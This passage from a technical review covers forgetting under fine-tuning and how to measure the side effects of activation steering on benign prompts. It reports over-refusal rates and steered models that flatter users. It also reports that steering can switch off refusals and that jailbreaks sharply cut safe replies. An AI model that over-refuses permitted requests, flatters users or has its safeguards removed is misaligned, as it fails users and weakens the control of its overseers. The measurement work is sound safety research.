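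Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found a similar inconsistency when they taught models new facts from documents. When the models were trained on synthetic news stories, divergence correlated positively with losses in instruction following and mathematics (0.22 to 0.54). When they were trained on biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative (−0.40 to −0.55).

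Each correlation is based on only six results, so an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. Training on the biomedical documents also generally caused less forgetting, so there was less forgetting to predict. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence against the claim in *RL's Razor*, although these experiments don't support it either.

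Padmanabhan and colleagues have better evidence that the direction of drift matters. Fine-tuning mostly damaged instruction following, mathematics and coding, the skills that had improved most between the pretrained model and the finished chat model. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier improvement and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth, Qwen3-8B. On a set of reasoning tasks, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 47.4% to 53.9% after fine-tuning, closer to the 56.5% its pretrained version had scored. Fine-tuning seems to have moved these models partly back towards their pretrained behaviour, and the amount of drift alone would not have shown which skills were at risk.

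### Learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small student models to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities. They varied the learning rate separately from two factors that usually change with the training method: whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text, and which of the two came first in the KL divergence used as the loss. In the main experiments, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning.

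The average score on seven older benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The source of the training text made little difference by comparison. Across more closely spaced learning rates on the arithmetic task, training on the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every matched comparison. The lower rate didn't necessarily reduce learning much, since accuracy on the new tasks stayed between 71% and 73% whenever the teacher came first in the loss.

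These results count against the idea that on-policy text is what protects old skills. They are compatible with the KL claim, because larger steps may cause more forgetting by moving the model further.

Learning rate can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues used the same initial rate for fine-tuning and GRPO, and only fine-tuning caused severe forgetting. Equal rates don't guarantee equal movement, however, since GRPO gets no reward gradient from a group whose answers all score the same. For their 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate was $5 \times 10^{-6}$, half the lower rate that Piskorz and colleagues used, and the model still lost 27.8 to 38.5 points after fine-tuning. The largest students in the learning-rate study had 1.5 billion parameters, so a rate that is safe for them may be too high for a larger model.

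Padmanabhan and colleagues also found a difference between training objectives at the same learning rate. In their method, DiSC, a frozen copy of the model reads the start of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model being trained learns to match those predictions without being given the start. At the highest of five learning rates, DiSC lowered the IFEval score about half as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, and the model learned more of the new facts.

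### Self-distillation over four tasks

Wang and colleagues, who proved the excess-KL theorem, tested whether learning from the model's own answers is enough to prevent forgetting. In their self-distillation experiments, the model writes the answers itself, as in GRPO, but learns to match the probabilities that the teacher, a better-informed copy of the model, assigns at every token.

In one experiment, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. Self-distillation with a frozen teacher learned faster than GRPO at first, raising the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. After all four tasks, however, its mathematics score had fallen back to 34.4%, and tool use had dropped from a base of 48.90% to 9.93%, even though the model had trained on it. GRPO finished above the base model in every category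 and changed the weights and answers least.

Self-distillation used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, ten times the $10^{-6}$ used for GRPO. GRPO made four updates per batch instead of one, but that offsets only part of the gap. Since a fivefold increase caused a loss of more than 11 points in the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, a tenfold difference could account for much of the forgetting here. The comparison shows that on-policy answers are not enough to prevent forgetting, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the denser training signal.

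A comparison within self-distillation avoids this problem. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step, the model collapsed after the third task and its scores stayed near zero. With a frozen teacher and the same learning rate, the model forgot a lot but didn't collapse. A moving teacher can pick up the student's mistakes and then train the student on them.

The losses also depended on the distance between the training task and the test. Wang and colleagues measured this distance by comparing embeddings, vectors that summarise a text's meaning. After self-distillation on a single task, scores mostly rose on very similar tests and on very distant ones, and the largest losses were on tests in between. With a frozen teacher, the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 62.9% to between 58.7% and 61.6%, depending on which of the four tasks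 the model trained on. With GRPO, it fell by less than a point for every task. The researchers suggest that tests at intermediate distances are close enough to the training task to be affected by it but too different to benefit. If so, a developer should check benign inputs that resemble the training data as well as general benchmarks.

### Changing the amount of drift directly

Few of these experiments manipulate drift directly. The experiments with oracle labels do, by moving the training target closer to the base network. The correlations in language models come from measuring drift only after training. Changing the learning rate or the source of the answers affects other things besides drift, so drift may not be the only cause of a difference in forgetting.

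Merging weights comes closest to isolating the effect of the amount of drift. Wang and colleagues took the model after self-distillation on mathematics and moved all its weights halfway back to their original values, which halved the change without altering its direction in weight space. The model's GPQA score rose from 58.7% to 62.3%, compared with 62.9% originally. Its score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 74.5% to 76.4%, compared with 81.6% originally. Less drift therefore meant less forgetting on both tests, but the model recovered most of its loss on GPQA and only about a quarter of its loss on the puzzles.

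A second version also kept only the 16 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix. The logic score rose further, to 79.4%, which again suggests that direction matters. But the competition mathematics score fell from 56.4% to 50.2% and a 3-point gain on tool use disappeared, because shrinking an update removes wanted changes along with unwanted ones.

A KL penalty is another way to intervene. Padmanabhan and colleagues added one to fine-tuning on the synthetic news stories, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the learning rate unchanged:

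| Model | IFEval, original | IFEval, fine-tuned | IFEval, with penalty | New facts, fine-tuned | New facts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.7% | 64.4% | 70.0% | 44.6% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% | 65.8% | 69.8% | 40.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 75.5% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.3% | 68.1% | 64.9% | 35.1% | 33.7% |

The penalty recovered most of the loss on the smallest model and part of it on two others, but made the Llama model slightly worse. All four models learned fewer of the new facts with the penalty. Lowering the learning rate worked better for Qwen2.5-7B, which then scored 76.7% on IFEval and still answered 36.3% of the questions about new facts. The penalties tested by Riemer and colleagues and by Chavan and colleagues had equally mixed results. Limiting drift on the training data is therefore a reasonable precaution, but a developer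 can't infer from a small divergence on that data that the model's other outputs have been preserved.

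## Measuring change on benign inputs

A modified model can stay close to the original on its training data and still change elsewhere, so a developer has to measure change on benign inputs directly. The simplest procedure is to collect benign prompts, run the base model on them twice and the modified model at least once, and compare the replies. The differences between the two base model runs give the noise floor, which the developer needs in order to tell how many of the modified model's differences come from the intervention.

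### The noise floor

Two runs can differ even at temperature zero, when the program always picks the most likely token, because the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added and so how the sums are rounded. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit changes the chosen token only when the top two scores are close.

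Numerical nondeterminism can have a large effect on scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared runs at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, or almost three of the test's 30 problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation nearly disappeared.

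The inference engine, the program that runs the model, can also change outputs. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reports that changing only the routine that computes attention altered the text on 39% to 55% of prompts. Verma also cites a study in which the success rate of jailbreaks changed by 8.9 points when the same weights ran in different engines. If the steering code needs its own engine, the developer should also run the base model in that engine, with the steering strength set to zero.

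One repeat run may not be enough to estimate the noise floor. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, found that storing the weights in 4 bits changed 139 decisions in one model and 136 in another. Restarting the same 4-bit models changed up to 20 and 22 decisions, respectively. For one model, the second and third starts disagreed on only 4 decisions, but each disagreed with the first on 22. A developer who compared only the later two would have underestimated the noise more than fivefold. At 16 bits, restarting changed no decisions in one model and 4 in the other. The modified model can therefore have a different noise floor from the base model, so both need repeat runs. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland then report each effect as the excess over the noise floor.

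### Comparing the texts

Exact match is the share of prompts on which two runs produce the same text, token for token. Suppose two runs of the base model match on 90% of benign prompts. If the base and steered models match on 88%, steering accounts for only about 2 of the 12 points of mismatch, but if they match on 20%, it accounts for about 70 of the 80 points.

Exact match is less useful for long replies. If each token has an independent 0.5% chance of differing between two runs, only 8% of 500-token replies match, and practically no 5,000-token replies do. The first point of divergence (the position of the first differing token) is still informative, and at that rate it averages about token 200. If steering lowers the average to token 20, it has made changes about ten times as frequent, even though exact match on 5,000-token replies is near zero in both cases. Tokens after the first difference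 are hard to interpret because each model is then continuing a different text.

### Divergence on fixed text

Giving both models the same text avoids this problem. The base model writes a reply to each benign prompt, and both models then read that reply and compute next-token probabilities at every position. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, averages three measures over the positions:

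$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t), \qquad \text{TV} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v \max\big(0,\; p_t(v)-q_t(v)\big)$$

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{T}\,\#\{t : \text{the most likely token differs}\}$$

Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the base and modified models' probabilities at position $t$, and TV is the total variation distance, the amount of probability moved from some tokens to others. The base model comes first in the KL divergence, as in Luo and colleagues' bound on forgetting.

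In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", the next token "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If an intervention moves 0.05 from "all" to "the", the total variation is 0.05, the KL divergence is 0.0065 nats, and "all" is still the most likely token. If it moves 0.10, the total variation doubles, the KL divergence quadruples to 0.026 nats, and "the" becomes the most likely token.

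Almeida Felicio compared these measures on 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The flip rate was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence is harder to convert into a flip rate, because the same average can produce different flip rates depending on how the change is spread over the tokens. For example, suppose two sets of texts both average 0.01 nats per token. In the first, every token diverges by 0.01 nats. In the second, one token in 25 diverges by 0.25 nats and the rest don't change. Using Almeida Felicio's typical ratios, about 5% of the most likely tokens would flip in the first set and 1% in the second.

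KL divergence therefore works well for comparing interventions on one model and one set of texts, but poorly for comparing results across papers. Ranking copies by KL divergence gave the wrong order of flip rates in only 0.2% of pairs when the model and texts were the same, but in 11% of pairs when they differed, compared with 1% for total variation. The study covered compression, which disturbs token scores much like random noise. A steering vector pushes activations in a chosen direction, so the ratio of flips to total variation may differ.

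Very small divergences are also hard to compute. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that a standard KL function was least accurate for the models closest to the original, and that it gave negative or infinite values for some tokens. A good intervention should produce divergences this small on benign text, so the developer needs high-precision arithmetic to measure them. Flip rates have a similar problem. In Almeida Felicio's 16-bit runs, the top two tokens tied exactly at a median of 1.16% of positions, where a tiny disturbance can cause a flip.

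None of these measures distinguishes good changes from bad ones. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) found that KL divergence tracked how often compressed models disagreed with the original, but had no significant relation to their overall benchmark scores after accounting for disagreement rate. In an extreme case from Almeida Felicio, two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B produced the same divergence, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

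### Right answers that turn wrong

Researchers also count how many whole answers flip between right and wrong. Suppose a base model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. After an intervention, 50 right answers become wrong and 50 wrong answers become right. Accuracy is still 70%, but the flip rate is 10%. The benign inputs here are the 700 questions the model originally got right, and it now gets about 7% of them wrong.

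*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure for compressed models. Across six compression schemes and seven tests, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The measure excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have added 20–40% to the number of flips on multiple-choice tests.

Gains and losses often balance because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B-chat's chosen option led the next one by an average of 0.76 in probability when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compression to 4 bits changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model that starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them and change 53 wrong ones. If half of those 53 became right, accuracy would fall by only about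 0.4 points. The damage was easier to see in open-ended conversations, where GPT-4 rated compressed models with many flips significantly worse than the originals.

Developers often test steering on benign questions that the base model answered correctly in one run, which can exaggerate the damage steering does. If the base model gets each question right 90% of the time, it will get about 10% of the selected questions wrong in a second run, even without steering. Developers should compare the steered model with that second run.

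### Blind preference and over-refusal

For open-ended questions, a judge can compare the two models' replies without knowing which model wrote which. Showing the replies in random order keeps any preference for the first or second position from favouring one model. The results should list wins, losses and ties separately, unlike Schramowski and colleagues' image study, which combined wins with ties. Comparing two runs of the base model gives the noise floor here too, and their wins and losses should roughly balance.

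Over-refusal tests such as XSTest, PHTest and OR-Bench use harmless questions that look dangerous. The base model already refuses some of these questions, so they aren't all benign inputs in the sense used here. In tests by Goyal and Daumé, unsteered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 84% of PHTest questions and 43% of questions from the hard part of OR-Bench. To measure new refusals, a developer should look only at the questions that the base model answers. Otherwise, questions that only the steered model answers can offset new refusals in the overall refusal rate.

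### How many prompts are enough

Even if a developer sees no changes at all, the true rate may not be zero. If each benign prompt has an independent probability $p$ of changing, the chance of seeing no changes in $n$ prompts is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If steering changes a fraction $p$ of benign outputs, the probability of seeing no changes in $n$ independent prompts is about $e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when $np = \ln 20$, or about 3. With no observed changes, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about $3/n$. Seeing no changes in 100 prompts is compatible with a rate of 3%, or 30,000 changed replies per million. Ruling out a rate of 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest classifiers flagged, requires about 6,000 prompts with no changes.

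The rule assumes independent prompts. Ten rewordings of one question may all change together, and then count as little more than one prompt. The rule also doesn't apply when the noise floor is above zero. If two runs of the base model differ on 2% of 1,000 prompts, and the base and modified models differ on 2% of another 1,000, the estimated difference between the two rates is zero, with a 95% range of about ±1.2 percentage points. Accuracy is similarly uncertain. In the example with 50 flips each way, the unchanged score is compatible with a true gain or loss of about 2 points.

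### Comparing methods at equal effect

As with forgetting, a fair comparison of side effects has to hold success on the target constant. Suppose method A makes a model refuse 90% of harmful prompts and 8% of benign ones, while method B makes it refuse 70% and 3%. A might still have fewer side effects than B at the same success rate, because at a lower strength it might refuse 70% of harmful prompts and only 2% of benign ones. The developer should run each method at several strengths and compare side effects where the methods correct equally well. If a method can't reach the required level of correction at any strength, that is also worth reporting.

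### PatchBench

*PatchBench* measures both correction and side effects close to a model's actual failures. It ran 15,314 harmful prompts through eight open models and used a safety classifier, WildGuard, to find the unsafe answers. A language model ranked these by harmfulness, and the researchers then selected 50 failures per model by hand. The 400 failures concern weapons, hacking, and crimes such as fraud.

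Another language model, Mistral Large, then wrote 29 related prompts for each failure. Nineteen are harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with changed punctuation, capitals or spelling. The other ten are benign neighbours, of which five keep the structure of the original request but replace its purpose, and five reuse its dangerous words in a harmless question. For example, if the original is "How do I silence a pistol with household tools?", the neighbours might include "How do I quieten a squeaky door with household tools?" and "When did armies first use pistols?"

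The researchers tested uniform steering, CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer on four of the models. They counted how often each steered model refused the original prompt and its harmful variants, and how often it answered the benign neighbours. Without steering, the models refused 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts and answered 97% to 99% of the benign neighbours. The last two columns show the drop from the unsteered scores, in percentage points.

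| Model | Method | Harmful prompts refused | Loss on benign neighbours | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 4.4 | 4.88 |
| | AdaSteer | 87.9% | 14.2 | 2.50 |
| | CAST | 82.5% | 16.2 | 3.44 |
| | Uniform | 95.6% | 31.8 | 20.81 |
| Mistral-7B | AlphaSteer | 73.2% | 3.4 | 10.29 |
| | AdaSteer | 77.2% | 3.2 | 11.85 |
| | CAST | 67.5% | 7.8 | 1.16 |
| | Uniform | 89.9% | 36.0 | 21.62 |
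| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 23.3 | 2.50 |
| | AdaSteer | 88.5% | 31.8 | 5.81 |
| | CAST | 81.5% | 26.3 | 0.07 |
| | Uniform | 88.4% | 49.3 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 4.0 | 10.20 |
| | AdaSteer | 87.6% | 12.1 | 4.00 |
| | CAST | 58.5% | 22.0 | 0.52 |
| | Uniform | 87.1% | 70.4 | 17.20 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but lowered the share of benign neighbours answered by 26.3 points. AlphaSteer on Mistral-7B had the reverse pattern, losing 10.29 points on MMLU and only 3.4 on the neighbours, so neither score can replace the other. Among the three selective methods, the rank correlation between the two losses is about −0.6, meaning that settings with smaller losses on one measure tended to have larger losses on the other. That figure comes from only 12 results on four models.

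CAST's gate probably stays closed on most MMLU questions and opens on prompts that resemble harmful ones. The way the researchers chose settings may explain some of the other results. They tuned every method on validation prompts that included the same kinds of benign neighbours but no MMLU questions, so they could have missed a loss of general knowledge.

On Llama, AlphaSteer, AdaSteer and uniform steering all made the model refuse about 88% of harmful prompts, so their losses can be compared directly. AlphaSteer had the smallest loss on both measures. On Gemma, AlphaSteer lost less on the benign neighbours than AdaSteer but corrected far fewer harmful prompts, so the better method is unclear. On Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model, uniform steering kept more of the benign neighbours than AlphaSteer (94.5% against 74.8%), which appears to reverse the ranking, but it also made the model refuse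 fewer harmful prompts (62.5% against 79.7%).

Comparing the two kinds of benign neighbour helps to diagnose the errors. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer rarely refused questions because of a dangerous word, but often refused harmless requests with the same structure as a harmful one. On Gemma, CAST's performance fell more on questions that contained dangerous words than on the structurally similar requests.

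### Judge errors and altered answers

The *PatchBench* score for benign neighbours counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, so a model that answered every prompt with nonsense would score 100%. AlphaSteer's score of 95.8% on Mistral-7B therefore doesn't show that the answers stayed good, and the drop in MMLU is a reason to doubt that they did. Exact match, divergence on fixed text and blind preference on the same prompts would detect changes that counting refusals misses.

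The judge can also misread a reply. On a sample of 202, WildGuard agreed with the majority of three people 92.6% of the time. It missed 11 of 78 refusals (14%) and reported a refusal in 4 of the 124 other replies (3%). The researchers argue that this bias affects all methods equally and doesn't change their ranking. But it does shrink the differences between them. If $r$ is the true refusal rate, the expected reported rate is

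$$0.86\,r + 0.03\,(1-r)$$

For CAST on Llama-3.1-8B, a reported refusal rate of 29% corresponds to a true rate of about 31%, and the unsteered model's reported 3% to roughly zero. The real loss on benign neighbours would then be about 31 points instead of 26. This correction assumes the same error rates for every method, so if one method produces more half-refusals than another, the developer needs human labels for each method.

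Judge errors are a bigger problem when real refusals are rare. If a steered model refuses one in 1,000 benign prompts, a judge with a 3% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag about 30 replies as refusals for every real refusal. People can review the flagged replies, but they also need to sample the unflagged ones to find refusals the judge missed.

Automatic scoring of mathematics can be just as misleading. Verma scored the same Qwen3-8B answers with three rules for finding the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. In another test, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 92.0% when the limit on reply length was raised from 256 to 512 tokens, because the model could finish its answers. So an intervention that makes replies longer or changes their format can seem to damage mathematical ability when it has only disrupted the scoring.

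A low base score can also hide damage. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, Gemma-2-2B scored zero on GSM8K, largely because it ignored the required answer format. The score could not fall, so the reported change of zero did not show whether steering had done damage. Under more lenient grading, the steered and unsteered models performed about equally well.

### Side effects under unfamiliar prompts

Goyal and Daumé check for side effects on unrelated abilities (general specificity), on behaviour related to the target (control specificity), and on that related behaviour under unfamiliar prompts (robust specificity).

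They tested five methods for making over-cautious models more willing to answer. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as point changes from the unsteered score. "Partial orthogonalisation" removes much of the steering direction's overlap with the direction for justified refusals.

| | PHTest answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safe replies, plain harmful requests | Safe replies, with jailbreaks |
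|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered score | 84% | 55% | 45% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference of means | +8 | −7 | +5 | −4 | −28 |
| Linear probe | +10 | 0 | +2 | −10 | −30 |
| Supervised vector | +4 | −8 | +3 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +3 | +6 | −3 | −23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +9 | −1 | +2 | −3 | −25 |

On plain harmful requests, four of the five methods changed the share of safe replies by at most 4 points. On jailbreaks, every method lowered it by at least 19 points, a relative fall of 35% to 55%. The supervised vector lowered it the least, but it also reduced needless refusals the least, so the methods weren't compared at equal effect. The researchers found neither the 7-point nor the 8-point drop on MMLU statistically significant, but drops that large are not good evidence that general knowledge was preserved.

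A jailbreak moves a harmful request's activations towards the region that harmless requests occupy, which may explain the losses. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region also makes it more willing to answer the disguised request.

A second experiment showed the same pattern on harmless questions. Goyal and Daumé steered models to answer from a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. Without a document, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy changed little, by −6 to +3 points. When the document was on a related subject but irrelevant to the question, accuracy fell 21 to 25 points from 46%. For example, the question might be who won the US college basketball championship in 1994, and the document a sentence about the 1996 winner. A benign test set containing only questions without documents would have missed nearly all of this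 damage.

### Changes in other behaviours

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects across 18 datasets, covering subjects such as flattery, political opinions, moral judgement and reasoning. They steered three models to show less bias, make fewer false or unsupported statements, or stop refusing harmful requests. Steering a model to stop refusing tests how easily someone could disable a safeguard, so its side effects may differ from those of a correction.

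They summarise unintended change, which they call entanglement, as

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s'_k - s_k)^2}$$

where $s_k$ and $s'_k$ are the scores on dataset $k$ before and after steering, and the $K$ datasets exclude the target behaviour. Squaring stops a gain on one dataset from cancelling a loss on another. The summary can still hide a severe local problem. With 16 datasets, a 40-point drop on one of them gives $E = 10$, the same as a 10-point change on all of them. Each dataset's score is also an average, so right and wrong answers that flip in equal numbers add nothing to $E$.

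Reasoning hardly changed, with an average entanglement below 2%, so reasoning benchmarks alone would have missed the larger changes in other behaviours. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation, were the most vulnerable and worsened by up to 76%. Removing refusals often harmed moral judgement, by up to 26%. Steering against false statements also shifted political opinions, to the left in Gemma-2-2B and to the right in Llama-3.1-8B.

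Siu and colleagues also compare methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement. This ratio can't replace comparing methods at equal effect. A method that achieves 4% of the desired improvement with an entanglement of 0.5% gets the same ratio, 8, as one that achieves 80% with an entanglement of 10%. In their results, one method had ratios above 7 for reducing bias in two models, although every method achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement on bias.

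Measuring KL divergence on benign prompts is more useful for choosing settings. By default, the researchers rejected any combination of layer and strength that produced an average divergence above 0.1 nats on ordinary instructions. Dropping this check made steering against refusals and false statements more effective, but often more than doubled entanglement. The check covers only the first token of each reply, so it can miss changes that appear later. Extending it to whole replies would require the fixed-text method.

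### Choosing the benign prompts

Developers can use a random sample of real requests to estimate how much an intervention will affect the average user. Prompts close to the target show where it is most likely to fail, but they overstate the average effect. Suppose one in 1,000 benign requests resembles a *PatchBench* neighbour, and steering causes refusals on 26% of those. That is 260 needless refusals per million benign requests, which is a small share but a serious problem for someone who often asks such questions. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain only about one neighbour, so a developer needs to test neighbours separately from the random sample.

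The wording of the neighbours also affects the result. When *PatchBench* used GPT-4o instead of Mistral Large to write them, CAST's score on benign neighbours fell from 70.8% to 60.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 76.8% to 66.4% on Gemma-3-4B. The ranking of the methods by average score stayed the same. Two papers that test the same method on the same model could therefore report scores 10 points apart because their neighbours were written differently.

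The benign test prompts should also differ from the examples used to fit a gate or choose its threshold, as CAST's refusals of maths questions showed. Siu and colleagues found a related failure when they used the same kind of gate to reduce bias. The gate opened too often because questions about bias look so much like the ordinary instructions used for calibration. The most direct way to find such errors before users do is to test on subjects, languages and document types absent from the fitting data.
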